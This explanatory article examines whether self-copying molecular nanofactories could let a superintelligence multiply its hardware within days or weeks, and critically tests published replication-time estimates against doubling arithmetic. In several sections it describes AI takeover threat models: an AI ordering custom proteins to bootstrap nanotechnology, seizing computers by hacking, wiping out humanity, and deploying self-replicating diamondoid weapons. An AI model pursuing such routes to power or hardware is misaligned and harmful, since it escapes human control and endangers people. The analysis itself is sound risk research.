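# Molecular manufacturing as a route to rapid growth of a superintelligence's hardware

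## What is molecular manufacturing, and why would a self-copying factory matter?

Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed way of making products by guiding molecules to chosen positions so that each chemical bond forms where the design requires it. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s and early 1990s. The smallest machines would measure tens or hundreds of nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). A large enough collection of them could in principle build a copy of itself, but nobody has built such a collection. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) reports a new method for placing carbon atoms precisely, but describes Drexler's goal as still far from reality.

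The idea comes up in discussions of AI because hardware could limit how fast a superintelligence grows. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically all intellectual work, would still run on chips, and chip plants take years to build. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) points out that chip plants also don't produce more chip plants. Some writers nevertheless expect a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence, with large effects on the world, within days to months. A factory that could turn simple chemicals into computers and more factories would remove one of the main reasons to doubt a fast takeoff, provided that such a factory is possible and copies itself quickly.

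### Positional control

A chemist who mixes two substances in a flask cannot steer the molecules, which collide at all angles and react wherever a collision allows it. Skilled chemists still achieve a great deal, often by choosing molecules that react at only one site, but this gets harder as the molecules get bigger. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) gives the example of a chemist who wants to replace exactly one of the hundred hydrogen atoms on the surface of a lumpy molecule. Stirring in a reagent will seldom work, because it can also react with the other ninety-nine. At the time, the largest molecules that chemists could build to a complicated plan were chains, where the next link can only go on the end.

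Drexler's alternative is mechanosynthesis, chemistry in which a tool holds a reactive fragment and presses it onto a chosen site to form or break a bond. Other sites stay unchanged because nothing reactive comes near them. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the working cycle for diamond, in which the tool approaches the surface of the workpiece, adds or removes one or more atoms, withdraws, and recharges for the next step. In most designs, this happens in a very high vacuum. The tool positions a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so contrary to a common misunderstanding, it doesn't need tiny fingers to grip each atom.

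Chipmaking also produces very small features, but it does so by projecting a pattern onto silicon with light, called lithography, and then adding or removing material in bulk. Some of the added material is dopants, foreign atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The dose only needs to be approximately correct. *Molecular Manufacturing* (2008) notes that engineers neither specify nor know exactly how many dopant atoms end up in a given transistor, or where each one sits.

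Living cells come closer to what Drexler had in mind. A ribosome, the molecular machine that makes a cell's proteins, joins amino acids one by one in the order set by a strand of RNA. But it forms only one type of bond and adds only to the end of a chain, which then folds on its own. Larger structures form by self-assembly, in which parts drift in water and stick where their shapes match. According to the US National Academies, a bacterial ribosome's 55 or so proteins and several RNA molecules will assemble this way in a test tube under the right conditions.

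In self-assembly, the parts must encode the final structure, which makes them complicated, as Drexler (2015) told a US Department of Energy workshop. The products are also soft. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, notes that biology builds intricate structures from weak, perishable materials, while people shape strong materials such as diamond, silicon and metals far more coarsely than the atomic scale. Molecular manufacturing aims to combine biology's intricacy with the strength of these materials.

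Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, disputed that the chemistry would work. He argued in an exchange of letters with Drexler (Baum 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*) that pushing two molecules together mostly produces the wrong reaction, and that reliable control needs something very like an enzyme in a liquid. *Nanotechnology* (1995), an online notebook last revised in July 2026, refers readers to the writers Richard Jones and Philip Ball for more of the case against Drexler.

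### From assemblers to nanofactories

Drexler traced the idea to a 1959 talk in which the physicist Richard Feynman imagined factories building smaller factories, down to machines that build with atomic precision. Drexler published a first technical version in 1981, and *Engines of Creation* brought the idea to a wide audience in 1986. The book centred on the assembler, a proposed single microscopic machine that could build copies of itself as well as other products.

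*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's sketch of a self-copying machine. It looks like a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads a molecular instruction tape, and conveyors bring in molecules for the arm to attach. Drexler allowed about a million atoms for each arm and about 100 million for a simple computer. He put the whole machine at less than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. The machine would float in a bottle of chemicals and copy itself.

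Critics often took this to be a machine that could build anything. Drexler had written in the same book that assemblers could not, but he had also used the phrase "universal assemblers" in a section heading, which probably contributed to the misreading.

Drexler argued more cautiously in *Nanosystems* (1992) than in *Engines*. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he explains that *Engines* tried to estimate the outer boundary of what might become possible after many generations of machines building better machines. *Nanosystems*, by his account, made the case for a narrower range of machines and materials, to a higher standard of proof. The book covers placement errors, radiation damage and waste heat before it discusses manufacturing systems, and its worked example of such a system is a factory.

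That factory is the forerunner of the nanofactory, a proposed enclosed factory whose smallest machines are molecular and whose products can be large enough to handle. It would take in feedstock, simple molecules such as acetylene or carbon dioxide that serve as raw material. Its smallest machines would build tiny parts by mechanosynthesis. Larger machines would then join these parts in stages, each handling bigger parts than the last, a process called convergent assembly. Freitas and Merkle report Drexler's estimate that going from molecules to a car would take only ten stages if each stage joined a thousand pieces into one.

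The factory had practical advantages over the free-floating assembler. Each assembler had to carry its own computer, which by Drexler's count made up most of the device. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003), one computer directs a few thousand fabricators, Phoenix's term for the small devices that do the chemistry. A factory can also give each job to a specialised machine, which Drexler considers necessary for efficient production, whereas a lone assembler needs every tool on board.

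The public also feared machines that roam and copy themselves without limit, which became known as "grey goo". In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of such machines had held back sensible discussion. He and Phoenix had argued that systems without self-replicating machines were simpler and more efficient, and the nanofactories he described to Smalley contained "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots".

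This change of design still allows rapid growth. No single device inside the factory needs to copy itself, but the whole factory can make another factory, most likely as several pieces that then fit together. The number of factories can therefore double, just as the number of assemblers could.

Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas did much of the later design work. In the 1990s Merkle wrote a series of papers on positional control, convergent assembly and what he and Freitas call the broadcast architecture, in which the small machines receive control signals from outside and so need no computers of their own. The two began working together in 2000, and by 2010 their Nanofactory Collaboration had grown to 25 participants at 13 institutions.

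Freitas and Merkle differ from Drexler on bootstrapping, which means using existing tools to build the first machine that can build the rest. They want to go directly to diamond, while Drexler would start with biological molecules in water and move to harder materials step by step. As far as the Nanofactory Collaboration knows, the first comprehensive description of a path to a working nanofactory came out only in 2025.

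### The arithmetic of copying

A single molecular machine would take far too long to build anything large. One gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A device that places a million atoms per second, roughly the rate at which a fast enzyme processes molecules, would need 5 × 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 1.6 billion years, to build a gram of carbon product. Phoenix makes the same point to explain why a fabricator alone is not a factory.

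The solution is to run an enormous number of devices in parallel. In Phoenix's design, each fabricator makes one block 200 nanometres across per production cycle, and each stage of assembly joins eight blocks into one twice as wide. After nineteen stages, the product is about ten centimetres across and contains 8¹⁹, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, of the original blocks, so the factory needs that many fabricators to make it in one cycle. No existing tool could build that many one at a time, so the fabricators would have to make more fabricators.

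If every machine makes a copy of itself and the copies do the same, the stock grows by doubling:

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here N₀ is the initial stock, N is the stock after time t, and T is the doubling time. Drexler's floating assembler shows how strong the effect is. It has to place a billion atoms to copy itself and places a million per second, so it finishes a copy in 1,000 seconds. Working alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. If the copies also make copies, the number of machines doubles 36 times in ten hours, to more than 68 billion. If the machines are mostly carbon, they would together weigh between one and two milligrams at that point. Their total mass would pass a gram in the thirteenth hour and a tonne within a day, whereas one assembler working alone would need 1.6 billion years to make a gram. The 1,000 seconds is Drexler's assumption. Phoenix expected a production cycle of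 his factory to take hours.

The quantities that matter for AI hardware are much larger than a gram. Growing from one microgram to a million tonnes means multiplying the stock by 10¹⁸, which takes about 60 doublings, since 2⁶⁰ is about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. If the doubling time T is an hour, this takes about 60 hours, or two and a half days. If T is a day, it takes about 60 days, and if T is a week, about fourteen months.

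Making the first machine a million times heavier, a gram instead of a microgram, would save only 20 of the 60 doublings. The stock would weigh about a kilogram after 30 doublings and about 1,100 tonnes after 50, so the last ten would produce 99.9 percent of the total. A shortage of raw material or power would therefore go unnoticed for most of the process and then stop it near the end.

The calculation does depend on T, the doubling time, which is easy to confuse with the replication time that published designs usually give. The replication time is how long one machine or factory needs to make a complete copy of itself. The doubling time is how long the total stock takes to double, including delays, failures and the building of the energy supply, and it can be much longer. One reason is yield, the fraction of attempted operations, parts or copies that come out as designed. If a factory copies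 itself in a day but half of its copies fail, the stock does not double in a day. Another reason is the energy payback time, which is how long an energy system needs to produce the energy that was used to build it. If the factories run only on solar panels that they build themselves, and each panel has an energy payback time of a year, the stock cannot go on doubling every day, however fast the machinery is.

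The formula also assumes that the factory can make all of its own parts. The share that a self-copying system can make is called its closure. A system with full closure needs no parts from outside, but it still needs feedstock and energy. Freitas and Merkle describe a simple system with partial closure, in which tiny robot arms on two surfaces build more arms, so that their number goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The arms only assemble parts made by lithography, and their power and control signals also come from outside. Their number can keep doubling only as long as the supply of parts doubles too.

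Even a small gap in closure requires large imports over 60 doublings. A factory system that makes 99 percent of its own mass would have to import 10,000 tonnes of parts to reach a million tonnes. If those parts are chips from a conventional plant, the system can grow no faster than the plant can deliver them.

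## What is the argument that a superintelligence could multiply its hardware in days or weeks?

The doubling formula applies to anything that copies itself, including bacteria. Turning it into a prediction about AI takes six premises:

1. Physics allows molecular factories that copy themselves.
2. A superintelligence could design one mostly by reasoning and simulation.
3. It could get the first one built with existing laboratories or commercial services.
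4. The number of factories would double in hours to weeks.
5. The factories would have enough matter and energy to keep doubling.
6. They could make computers that the AI can run on.

The premises of this argument come from writings published between 2008 and 2026, whose claims differ considerably in strength. No single text lays the argument out like this.

### Who makes the argument

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early and detailed version of the argument in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). He argued that a fast-thinking AI would look for "rapid infrastructure", a means of acting on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. He thought molecular nanotechnology, his name for molecular manufacturing, suited this purpose because its basic operations are fast and because atoms are precise parts in ready supply, so the machinery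 could copy itself. In his illustration, the AI orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories and uses them to build crude molecular machines, which then build better ones. He guessed that this would take about a week from the moment the AI could work out how proteins fold. He added that this was only the scenario he had thought of, and that a superintelligence might find a better way.

His blog post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) makes a different case, mainly about an AI that improves its own software. It never mentions nanotechnology and calls better hardware "in some ways the least interesting factor". The post was part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which the two later published as a book. Elsewhere in that debate, Yudkowsky expected an AI to pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or hours, and thought it would then probably develop full molecular manufacturing soon.

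The philosopher Nick Bostrom retells the mail-order protein scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014), but technology research is only one of six "superpowers" he lists that would help an AI take control of the world. The others, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises them, are intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking and economic productivity. An AI has a superpower if it substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined in one of these areas. An AI could use hacking to steal existing computers, which would multiply its hardware without any new factory.

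Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took up the argument again in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe factories that double every hour and call the engineering "mostly like a cognitive challenge", but say the book's case doesn't depend on this. The book's takeover story deliberately gives the AI no general ability to build things atom by atom.

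The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects a large population of superhuman AI agents to develop molecular nanotechnology or something equally extreme "a year or two into this process". Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes this prediction as an example of a bold claim that needs more support.

Yudkowsky's week and Cotra's year or two both cover the time until the first working molecular machinery. The hour in the 2025 supplement is a doubling time, which applies only once a factory exists.

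### The premises in their strongest form

Algae show that the laws of nature allow microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves within a day. They are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide and run on sunlight. *If Anyone Builds It* gives a doubling time of ten to twenty hours for many strains, and just over two hours for one developed recently. Their ribosomes make proteins, which can build other materials, as proteins do in bone and wood.

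Yudkowsky and Soares treat life as a lower limit on what engineers could achieve. Evolution works by small changes, each of which usually has to be useful by itself, so it is unlikely to produce a device such as a molecular arm, which is useless until it is complete. Evolution also favours proteins, partly because weak forces hold their folds in place, so a mutation can alter a protein slightly without ruining it. Engineers can use stronger materials and change many parts at once. Aircraft, for example, carry loads ten thousand times heavier than the strongest birds can, at more than ten times the speed.

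Aircraft and the other machines in these comparisons each beat biology at one task, but none of them copies itself. Algae do copy themselves, but they are made of soft parts and live in water. The case that a factory could copy itself as algae do while building with diamond rests on calculations, especially those in Drexler's *Nanosystems*.

The claim that a superintelligence could design such a factory mostly by thinking allows for some experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than a human, or about 27 years of thought per day. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists ways it could use that time to reduce its need for tests. It could find answers in old data, run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is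 right.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. The argument for rapid hardware growth assumes that molecular manufacturing resembles the first group, but how far thought can replace laboratory work is still disputed.

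The claim about existing laboratories doesn't depend on proteins either. Yudkowsky reasoned that an AI whose path is blocked would pick another, and that it would combine weak tools into strong ones much as a hacker combines small flaws to take over a computer. In the 2025 supplement, he and Soares make the same point with aircraft, arguing that the designs that failed in the seventeenth century and earlier did not show that flight was impossible. That is true, but the first powered aeroplane didn't fly until 1903, so a seventeenth-century optimist would have been right that some design works but could have been wrong by more than two centuries about when. Having many possible routes makes it more likely that one succeeds, but it doesn't show that any would take only a week.

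If Anyone Builds It relies on Drexler's calculations for the speed of copying and adds that some organisms copy themselves in less than an hour. The premise is usually stated as a copying time of "hours to weeks", but the long end of that range is too slow for the conclusion. The stock would have to double about every 11 hours to complete the 60 doublings from a microgram to a million tonnes in four weeks, and about every 2.8 hours to complete them in one week. If the first factory weighed a kilogram, it would need only 30 doublings to reach a million tonnes, and doubling every 22 hours would be fast enough to finish in four weeks. With a doubling time of two weeks, even the kilogram factory would need more than a year.

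Trees are the main precedent for getting matter and energy from the surroundings, since they make wood largely from carbon they take out of the air. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that molecular factories could likewise get energy from sunlight and material from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in air. They cite a calculation by Freitas in which such machines multiply until they black out the sky in less than three days. Freitas considered this the fastest possible case. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because he assumed radiation shielding would make up most of each machine's mass, and they think that much shielding is unnecessary. They call his figure a middling estimate and suggest, as a judgement rather than a derived result, that the true limit could be three hours or thirty days, but almost certainly isn't three years.

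The last premise, that the output can be computers, gets the least attention. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that molecular nanotechnology could probably produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all human brains combined. In 1992 Drexler analysed computers made of sliding diamond rods, because they were easier to analyse than electronic ones. In 1996 he and Merkle analysed a design that would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation, though with less cautious assumptions. Algae are not a precedent for making computers, because they contain nothing like a fast digital processor. However quickly the extra mass doubled, it would count as hardware growth only if the AI could also run its software on the new machines and link them into one system.

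### Before ordinary industrial growth, or after it

Proponents disagree about when molecular manufacturing would arrive. In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario it comes early, and the AI starts with existing laboratories and delivery services, needing no robot workforce, new power stations or extra chip plants. Molecular manufacturing then replaces ordinary industrial growth. Only this version lets a superintelligence multiply its hardware within weeks of its creation.

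In the other version, molecular manufacturing comes last. *The industrial explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, places nanotechnology after AI-directed human labour and after robot factories that copy themselves about once a year. By then, the AIs would have had years of industrial growth and a large stock of ordinary chips. Molecular manufacturing would speed up an expansion already under way, so it could not be the initial cause of the fast takeoff.

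The late version also assumes less, because engineers could build the first machine with instruments designed for the job and run huge numbers of experiments in parallel. Objections to using mail-order proteins are therefore a problem mainly for the early version. Even if it is plausible that AIs would develop molecular manufacturing after a decade of robot-built laboratories, that is not by itself a reason to expect it within a week.

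The hardware could grow before or after an AI takes control. In a debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow at ordinary rates until an AI killed everyone, so people would never see a period of explosive growth. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, mentions the "crazy technologies" that AIs might create for their own purposes after wiping out humanity.

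If the AI already has control, it can spend a year or a decade on its first molecular factory without a rival overtaking it, so the argument no longer depends on hardware multiplying in days. But the AI must have gained control by other means, using computers that humans built. It must also keep those computers powered and repaired until it can replace them, which is difficult if the takeover has wrecked the industry that supplies them.

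In some of these scenarios, molecular machines are also the weapon. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on such claims, quotes Yudkowsky's "lower bound" scenario from 2022, in which an AI builds diamond-like artificial bacteria that multiply using solar power. Such a weapon would need to copy itself quickly and have a supply of energy, but it wouldn't need to compute much, so it might be possible even if molecular factories made poor computers. If nobody can build the first such factory, neither the weapon nor the hardware explosion is possible.

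### Development, first machine, growth

The time from the arrival of a superintelligence to a large stock of new hardware is a sum of three parts:

total time = development + building the first machine + growth by copying

Development time includes designing the machine and running any tests the design requires. The time to build the first machine includes ordering or making the tools, waiting for them, and repeating steps that fail. The time for growth by copying is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. The total is somewhat shorter than the sum of these three times if some of the work overlaps, for instance if the AI improves a design while a laboratory makes the early parts.

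The doubling time affects only how long the copying stage takes. Even if molecular factories could double in number every hour, we could infer almost nothing from that about how long the first one would take to invent and build. Similarly, a computer program takes seconds to copy, whether its author spent an afternoon or ten years writing it. The table uses hypothetical values for development and the first machine, and assumes 60 doublings, as before.

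| Development plus first machine | Total if stock doubles hourly | Total if stock doubles daily | Total if stock doubles weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 9.5 days | 67 days | 14 months |
| 1 year | 1 year | 14 months | 26 months |
| 10 years | 10 years | 10.2 years | 11.2 years |

The total comes to days or weeks only if the first machine can be developed and built quickly and its copies also multiply quickly. If developing and building the first machine takes ten years, cutting the doubling time from a day to an hour shortens the wait by about two months. Much of the published argument is about how fast the copies could multiply. Epoch AI complains that hardly anyone has worked out how hard such technologies are to develop.

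Faster thinking shortens only the part of development that consists of thinking. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes this with the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a clever enough AI would find ways to shorten the hour in the shop as well. For molecular manufacturing, how much an AI could shorten the parts of development other than thinking is probably the largest uncertainty in the estimate.

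### The claimed feedback

Some versions of the argument add a loop: more computers let the AI think more, so it designs a better factory, which makes more computers. The general idea appears in *Hard Takeoff*. If a constant research effort improves some capability y, then y grows in a straight line, y = mt, where t is time and m is the rate of improvement. If the capability itself does the research, its growth depends on its current level:

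dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt)

This is the same growth as compound interest. Yudkowsky expected the real process to be less smooth than the equation. He thought self-improvement would either die out quickly or accelerate rapidly, and that gradual improvement was unlikely.

A reader objects in a comment under the post that the equation contains no such dividing line, since m can take any value and growth is exponential in every case. The objection is right about the equation. y doubles every hour if m is 0.69 per hour, and every year if m is 0.69 per year. Feedback alone therefore doesn't imply that hardware would multiply in days or weeks. Yudkowsky himself doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively, and made only a qualitative forecast.

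The post also considers a sudden gain in hardware. In its example, an AI running on a thousand processors has planned improvements that would take it fifty years, and then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Yudkowsky supposes that 10,000 times as much computing might make an AI only ten times better at improving itself. That would still cut the fifty years to five, or less if the early improvements sped up the later ones.

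If molecular factories double the stock of computers every hour, it grows 10,000-fold in about 13 hours, and by the same ratio a redesign that would have taken 100 days then takes ten. But ten days allows another 240 doublings, and the factories would run out of matter or energy long before that, so the better design would arrive after the growth had stopped. If the first factories instead need a month to double, the 10,000-fold growth takes about 13 months, and a ten-day redesign that halves the doubling time would help a great deal. The feedback therefore matters most when copying is slow, which is also when the hardware is least likely to multiply within weeks.

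The loop can't speed up work on the first factory, because the computers it would supply don't exist yet. Until that factory works, the AI has to rely on better software and on whatever conventional chips it can buy, rent or steal.

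## How fast could a nanofactory copy itself?

A machine that builds a copy of itself has to carry out a certain number of operations, and it can do only so many per second. The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* (1999), turned this into a formula:

g = s / (n × a)

The replication time in seconds is g = s/(na), where s is the number of basic operations needed to build one copy, n is the number of working units in the machine, and a is the number of operations each unit performs per second. An operation might be placing one atom or a small group of atoms. Drexler's floating assembler is the simplest case. It places a million atoms per second, so it builds a billion-atom copy of itself in 1,000 seconds.

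Hall's own example of a simple machine, a single robot arm that receives its instructions from outside, is much slower. Hall doubts that anyone could build it from fewer than ten million atoms, a hundredth of Drexler's figure. But the arm must move in very fine steps to place atoms accurately, and Hall allows 10,000 steps per atom, including tool changes. At a million steps per second, the arm places 100 atoms per second, so a copy takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Sixty generations would take 69 days.

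Ordinary 3D printers follow similar arithmetic. *Fundamental Scaling Relationships in Additive Manufacturing* (Wirth, Li and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula in which printing time is proportional to the object's volume divided by the volume of its smallest feature. Halving the feature size therefore makes the job eight times as long. Real printers roughly fit this pattern, although printers of similar resolution differ in speed by several orders of magnitude. Even on optimistic assumptions, a 0.1-cubic-metre part with ten-micrometre features would take over a year to print. The fastest printers produce up to about 10⁸ features per second. To make four kilograms in three hours, Phoenix's factory would have to place about 2 × 10²² atoms per second, or 200 trillion times as many.

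Hall points out that adding arms to a self-copying machine doesn't make it copy itself faster. A machine with two arms builds twice as fast, but there is also twice as much of it to build, so n and s both double and g stays the same. Specialisation does help, because a device that makes only one kind of part can be both simpler and faster than a general-purpose arm.

Hall described a system of about 100 molecular mills that would copy itself in two milliseconds. Each mill is a tiny assembly line where a belt carries workpieces past fixed stations. With belts running at ten metres per second and stations ten nanometres apart, each mill would finish a billion parts per second. The whole system would contain 2 × 10¹² atoms. Hall meant this as the far end of the range, and no practical machine could run that fast. Phoenix estimates that his factory would use about 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram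 of product. If Hall's mills used the same energy per kilogram, one kilogram of them would draw 250 gigawatts while copying itself, about as much as 250 large nuclear reactors produce.

### The published estimates

Drexler later gave a much slower estimate for a single assembler than his first. The "minimal" assembler in *Nanosystems*, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and pressure waves in the surrounding liquid supply its power and instructions. Ten million pulses per second allow only about 200 operations per second, so the device needs about a day to build something as complex as itself. Freitas and Merkle designed a similar device that builds with acetylene. They judge it at least a thousand times slower than a living thing of the same size, which means nine days or more per copy. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, got a copying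 time of only 100 seconds by assuming Drexler's original rate of a million atoms per second for an assembler of 100 million atoms.

Drexler's figure of one hour, the best known for whole factories, describes a production rate. His desktop factory weighs about a kilogram and makes about a kilogram of product per hour. It would copy itself in an hour only if it could make all its own components, a condition that Freitas and Merkle state explicitly. *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* (Freitas 2006) assumes a slower machine that weighs ten kilograms and makes one kilogram per hour.

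| Design | Size | Assumed working rate | Replication time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's floating assembler (1986) | 10⁹ atoms | 10⁶ atoms per second | 1,000 seconds |
| Drexler's minimal assembler (1992) | 2 × 10⁷ atoms | 200 operations per second | about a day |
| Drexler's desktop factory (1992) | about 1 kg | 1 kg per hour | about an hour, if it can make all its parts |
| Freitas's assembler (1999) | 10⁸ atoms | 10⁶ atoms per second | 100 seconds |
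| Merkle-Freitas assembler | about 2 × 10⁸ atoms | 10⁷ control pulses per second | roughly nine days or more |
| Hall's single arm (1999) | 10⁷ atoms | 100 atoms per second | 28 hours |
| Hall's mills (1999) | 2 × 10¹² atoms | 10¹⁵ atoms per second | 2 milliseconds |
| Hall's staged factory (1999) | starts as the single arm, grows with each new design | doubles its copying speed with each new design | 28 hours at first; about eight days for the whole series |
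| Phoenix's nanofactory (2003) | just under 10 kg | 4 kg per three-hour cycle | 9 to 12 hours |
| Freitas's personal nanofactory (2006) | 10 kg | 1 kg per hour | ten hours, if it can make all its parts |

Most of the spread among the single assemblers comes from a, the working rate, which ranges from 100 atoms per second to a million. Neither figure comes from a measurement of such a machine. Freitas notes that getting parts to the machine could also limit growth. A part two nanometres wide drifts only about 26 nanometres through warm water in a microsecond, so a floating assembler that uses a million parts per second needs a dense supply close by.

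Phoenix took his working rate from an earlier estimate by Merkle, in which a device driven by pressure pulses assembles a billion atoms in 28 hours. Merkle thought the mechanism inside could run ten times faster if it didn't have to wait for pulses to travel through liquid, which gives a production cycle of about three hours. Phoenix called this figure "plausible, though not defensible". A more aggressive guess by Merkle would cut the cycle to fifteen minutes.

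The factory weighs a little over nine kilograms and makes four kilograms of product per cycle. Phoenix adds one cycle to replace blocks damaged by radiation, and estimates that a copy takes three or four cycles, or nine to twelve hours. The overview of the same paper, however, gives a figure of fifteen hours.

Merkle's 28 hours corresponds to about 10,000 atoms per second, while Drexler got only 200 operations per second from the same number of pulses. If Phoenix had started from Drexler's rate, made it ten times faster in the same way, and counted one atom per operation, his cycle would take about eight days and a copy about a month. The whole factory's replication time thus depends on details of a tiny fabricator that Phoenix deliberately left unspecified.

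The blogger selenite0 (2004) thought Phoenix's basic design could work but rejected the copying time. The factory needs about 200 kilowatts of power and a large cooling plant, and a new factory is useless until it has both. selenite0 expected the power and cooling equipment to take much longer to build than the factory. Phoenix had suggested solar collectors and thin solid-state coolers but had not calculated the mass of the coolers. selenite0 also estimated that joining the blocks would take 23 minutes, not the few seconds Phoenix had allowed, but this matters little in a three-hour cycle.

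### Why smaller machines copy faster

Moving parts can reach about the same speed at any size, so a shorter arm finishes each stroke sooner. Drexler estimated that an assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm. For such an arm, making a million movements per second would be like a person moving an arm about once a minute.

If the parts shrink along with the machine, the number of strokes needed for a copy stays the same. The replication time falls in proportion to the machine's length, or to the cube root of its mass, so a machine a thousand times lighter copies itself in a tenth of the time. In his exchange with Smalley, which Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler used the same reasoning to argue that making moving parts a million times smaller multiplies a factory's output per unit of mass by a million.

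This stops working at the scale of atoms, because the parts cannot shrink any further. A factory robot can install a finished motor in one movement, but Hall estimates that a molecular arm building from single atoms needs at least ten million operations to copy itself, which offsets much of the advantage of its speed.

In a large nanofactory, convergent assembly also makes bigger factories slower to copy. In Merkle's version, each cube-shaped unit receives parts from four similar units half as wide. Adding a stage doubles the width of the factory and makes it eight times as heavy. But the new stage has only four of the previous factories feeding it, so the output rises only fourfold. With eight times as much to build and four times the output, the factory needs twice as long to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle give Hall's proof that this holds whenever each stage is a scale model of the next:

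replication time = mass / output ∝ L³ / L² = L ∝ M^(1/3)

For a factory of width L and mass M, output grows only as L² because all products must leave through an opening in one face.

By this rule, if a one-kilogram factory copies itself in an hour, a one-tonne factory needs ten hours and a million-tonne factory needs 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Building many small factories instead of one large one avoids this delay. A million tonnes of separate one-kilogram factories could still double in an hour, if feedstock, power and instructions reached all of them in time.

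Hall also worked out a branching layout in which replication time grows only as the fourth root of mass. A thousandfold increase in mass would then multiply the time by 5.6 instead of 10. He cautioned that nobody knew whether real assembly machinery could be arranged that way.

Phoenix's factory avoids the rule in another way. Each of its larger stages combines eight smaller units instead of four, so output grows in proportion to mass, but the factory is mostly empty space. The slow step is the chemistry in the fabricators, which takes as long in a small factory as in a large one.

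### The comparison with living things

Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine real or proposed artificial systems. The line they fitted is

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. For a bacterium of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, this gives about 53 minutes. For one kilogram, it gives about 206 days.

Drexler's floating assembler fits the trend well. With a billion carbon atoms, it would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. The formula gives a copying time of 20 minutes for that mass, and Drexler estimated 17. The claims about factories large enough to handle are bolder. Drexler's one-hour factory is some 5,000 times faster than the trend for its mass, and Phoenix's is about 700 times faster.

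The large self-copying systems on the chart that would not use molecular machines are much closer to the trend line. A 100-tonne lunar factory that NASA studied in the early 1980s would copy itself in one year, compared with ten on the trend line. A 443-tonne space probe that Freitas proposed would take 54 years, compared with fifteen. Both figures come from paper designs.

Freitas and Merkle conclude that self-copying machines make commercial sense only at microscopic size, where capacity can grow a millionfold in days instead of years. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, so machines with a replication time of 1,000 seconds would need 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. Freitas and Merkle mistakenly give 200,000 seconds.

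The trend among organisms may be a limited guide to machines, partly because it mixes several kinds of measurement. Freitas and Merkle used the time between divisions for bacteria, the time to first flowering for trees, and the length of gestation for mammals and birds. By that measure a human replicates in nine months, although a newborn weighs only about a twentieth as much as an adult. If they had used the time to adulthood instead, large animals would have longer replication times, and the one-hour factory would be even further from the trend.

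The usual explanation for the quarter power is the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that carry material around a body. Freitas and Merkle leave open whether machines must follow the same law. They think molecular machines could probably replicate ten to a hundred times as fast as organisms of the same size if they used more power per kilogram. But even at a hundred times the speed, a one-kilogram factory would take two days to copy itself, about fifty times as long as Drexler's hour.

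A kilogram of bacteria may be a better comparison than a one-kilogram animal. In a well-stirred tank, fast-growing bacteria can double in under an hour while food, oxygen and cooling last, because each cell copies itself separately. A nanofactory would fall between the two, since its smallest machines would work side by side like bacteria, but their products would have to be assembled into one ordered structure. The trend is therefore only weak evidence against the one-hour factory, though such a factory would have no precedent among organisms of its size.

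Forethought looked at individual species instead. Its researchers thought bacteria might be too simple a model, since a self-copying industry needs machines that can go on to build everything else, so they used fast-breeding animals with brains. Fruit flies at 29 °C grow from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. In ideal conditions, two flies could become about 200 in eight days, doubling in a little over a day. Rats, the more cautious comparison, double in about six weeks. Forethought concluded that days or weeks was a reasonable limit on how fast robots could ever double.

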